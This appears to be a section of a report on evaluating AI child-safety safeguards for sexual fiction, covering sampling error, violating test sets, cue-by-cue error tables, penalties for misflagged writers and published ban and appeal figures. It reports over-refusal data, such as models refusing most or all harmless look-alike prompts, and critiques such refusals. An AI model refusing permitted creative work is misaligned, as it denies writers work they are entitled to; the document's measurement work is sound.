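Suppose a model refuses 12 of 200 permitted scenes. The observed rate is 6%, but another 200 scenes would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 3.5% to 10.2%. Two models with observed rates of 5% and 7% may therefore wrongly refuse equally often. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many scenes. With 48 refusals in 800 scenes, also a 6% rate, the range would be about 4.6% to 7.9%.

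Small samples are a bigger problem for measuring missed violations, because a good safeguard should miss very few. Suppose a system blocks all 200 violating texts in a test. If its true miss rate were 1.5%, it would still have about a 5% chance of this result (0.985^200), so a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate near 1.5%. Ruling out miss rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 texts without a miss.

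These calculations also hold only if the test resembles real use. A model that catches every obvious violation in a test may still miss violations that people have tried to disguise.

### The half that contains real violations

A developer that tests only permitted scenes could get a perfect score by switching off its safeguards. It therefore also has to test the same version of the system on texts that do sexualize minors.

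A trained child-safety team should hold this set, under legal advice. OpenAI points out that US law prohibits using CSAM, even simulated CSAM, for red teaming (testing a model by attacking it). Laws on written material vary by country, so the team's lawyers have to decide whether the team may keep confirmed violations from past enforcement for testing.

*There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, a 2026 commentary published by CNA, makes the same case as DiResta and Szóka for protecting good-faith testers. In November 2025 the British Home Office minister David Hanson proposed such a protection, called a "technology testing defence". His *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) describes it as covering tests of AI models for CSAM and two other kinds of illegal material. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*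 reports that authorized testers would include technology companies and child-safety groups. The proposal mainly concerned images, so a team working with text shouldn't assume that it applies.

Outsiders need only know which categories the set covers and how many texts are in each. Useful categories include:

- characters with a stated age under 18
- characters with no stated age whose lives show that they are minors
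- characters whose adult label conflicts with the rest of the text
- childlike emphasis
- characters whose age changes during a long conversation

The team should also compare misses by the character's race, because of the risk of adultification.

Researchers outside the company can safely test part of this by writing ordinary, nonsexual scenes about school or family life and asking the system whether each character is a minor. A system that mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult in a family breakfast scene will probably make the same mistake elsewhere. This test can't replace the team's because it doesn't measure how the system handles childlike emphasis.

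### Reporting both errors, cue by cue

Mittal's results show that a single number can be misleading. The table gives refusal rates for harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and for harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 30% |

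o4-mini looks best in the first column, and Llama looks best in the second. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused almost the same share of harmful prompts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 refused far more harmless ones, with no visible gain in protection on this test. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts cover many subjects besides sexual content.

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier to give more weight to stated adult ages, then tests it on 200 matched pairs and 200 violating texts for each cue.

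| Cue | Refusals due to the cue, before | Refusals due to the cue, after | Violations missed, before | Violations missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Girl" | 24 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| "Petite" | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| School setting | 30 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| All three | 72 of 600 (12%) | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 6 of 600 (1%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |

A developer that published only the refusals could announce a drop of nearly three-quarters. Over the same period, missed violations tripled.

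The change could still look worthwhile in total. If these rates held across the invented product's 99,500 permitted conversations and 500 violations, the new classifier would prevent about 8,600 wrongful refusals and miss 10 more violations. Even if each miss counts as much as 100 wrongful refusals, the benefit would be more than eight times the harm from the added misses.

All the new misses involve school settings, which suggests the developer would do better to keep the change for "girl" and "petite" and restore the old behavior for schools. That would cut wrongful refusals from 72 to 40 with no increase in observed misses. The developer should then test more violations containing "girl" and "petite", because two misses in 200 are compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 3.6%.

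OpenAI reported both sides of the trade-off for an image classifier released in November 2026. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Those figures fit OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, since making the same number of correct flags among 52% as many images nearly doubles precision.

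Early users' results were harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one company, fal, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The remaining 75% isn't a false positive rate, because some of those cases may have been violations that brought a lighter penalty. All of these results concern images, which give a classifier different evidence than stories do.

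### What each error costs

The mildest false positive interrupts a story, and the writer loses some time. If the refusal mentions minors, it also implies an accusation.

Account penalties are more serious. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that when ChatGPT detects such a request, the conversation stops, disappears from a signed-in user's history and can't be reopened. A writer flagged by mistake could therefore lose a draft. OpenAI may also suspend the account. It emails the user a reason and a link to appeal, but an appeal doesn't automatically restore access. Newsroom America and Kumari report that the suspension lasts 24 hours, while Business Today reports that OpenAI hasn't specified a standard length.

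OpenAI designed these warnings for people seeking abusive material, so a kiss that a classifier misreads should rarely trigger one. But it also bans accounts for trying to generate stories that put minors in sexual situations. A classifier that mistakes the nurse for a child could therefore put an account at risk of a ban, although trained staff review suspected abuse for OpenAI after a classifier flags it.

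A mistaken report to the authorities would be worse still. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* explains that US platforms must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they have actual knowledge of it. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement, so police might question an innocent writer about a love story.

A missed violation gives someone a sexualized depiction of a child. The user may also learn that an adult label is enough to get such a scene, then repeat the request and tell others, so a weakness that appears once in a test may produce many violations in use. Wrongful refusals don't spread this way. This difference is a good reason to weigh misses heavily and to look for the particular cue behind each one instead of making the whole system more likely to refuse.

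### Published bans, reports and appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and appeals every six months. The newest (Anthropic, 2026) include 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
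| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the latest period, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 0.4% of the number it imposed. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some wrongly banned people won't have appealed. It may well be below the 10.6% success rate of appeals, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't separate the bans for sexualizing minors. The rise in successful appeals therefore can't show whether its systems are misreading more fiction.

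Anthropic divides its reports to NCMEC by type. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known CSAM, 2,018 came from a classifier for new CSAM, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. These categories leave 254 reports unexplained, but they suggest that nearly all the reports came from uploaded files and few, if any, from fiction.

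OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 126,226 pieces of reported content for the same six months. It doesn't list bans, appeals or errors beside them. The totals aren't counts of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one item. They don't measure how much either company missed, since a rise could mean more abuse or better detection.

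The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. In its report for 2024, OpenAI included a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but gave no error rate there. It reported a 42% improvement in a combined measure of precision and violations found, but readers can't tell from this how many mistakes remained. Users could generally appeal an account termination to a human reviewer.

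OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no error or appeal rate and refers readers to separate data files. According to the letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in those files, so the suspension count will overstate how many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and its overview has no error rate.

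A developer could estimate how many of its bans for sexualizing minors are mistaken by auditing a random sample of them, including bans that nobody appealed. Reviewers who don't know the original reasoning would judge each case again. If they found 12 mistakes in 400 bans, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The developer could publish that result without releasing any user's text. To estimate how many violations its safeguards miss, the developer could also audit a random sample of the conversations they allowed. That sample would have to be much larger because violations are rare, and it would expose more private writing to reviewers.
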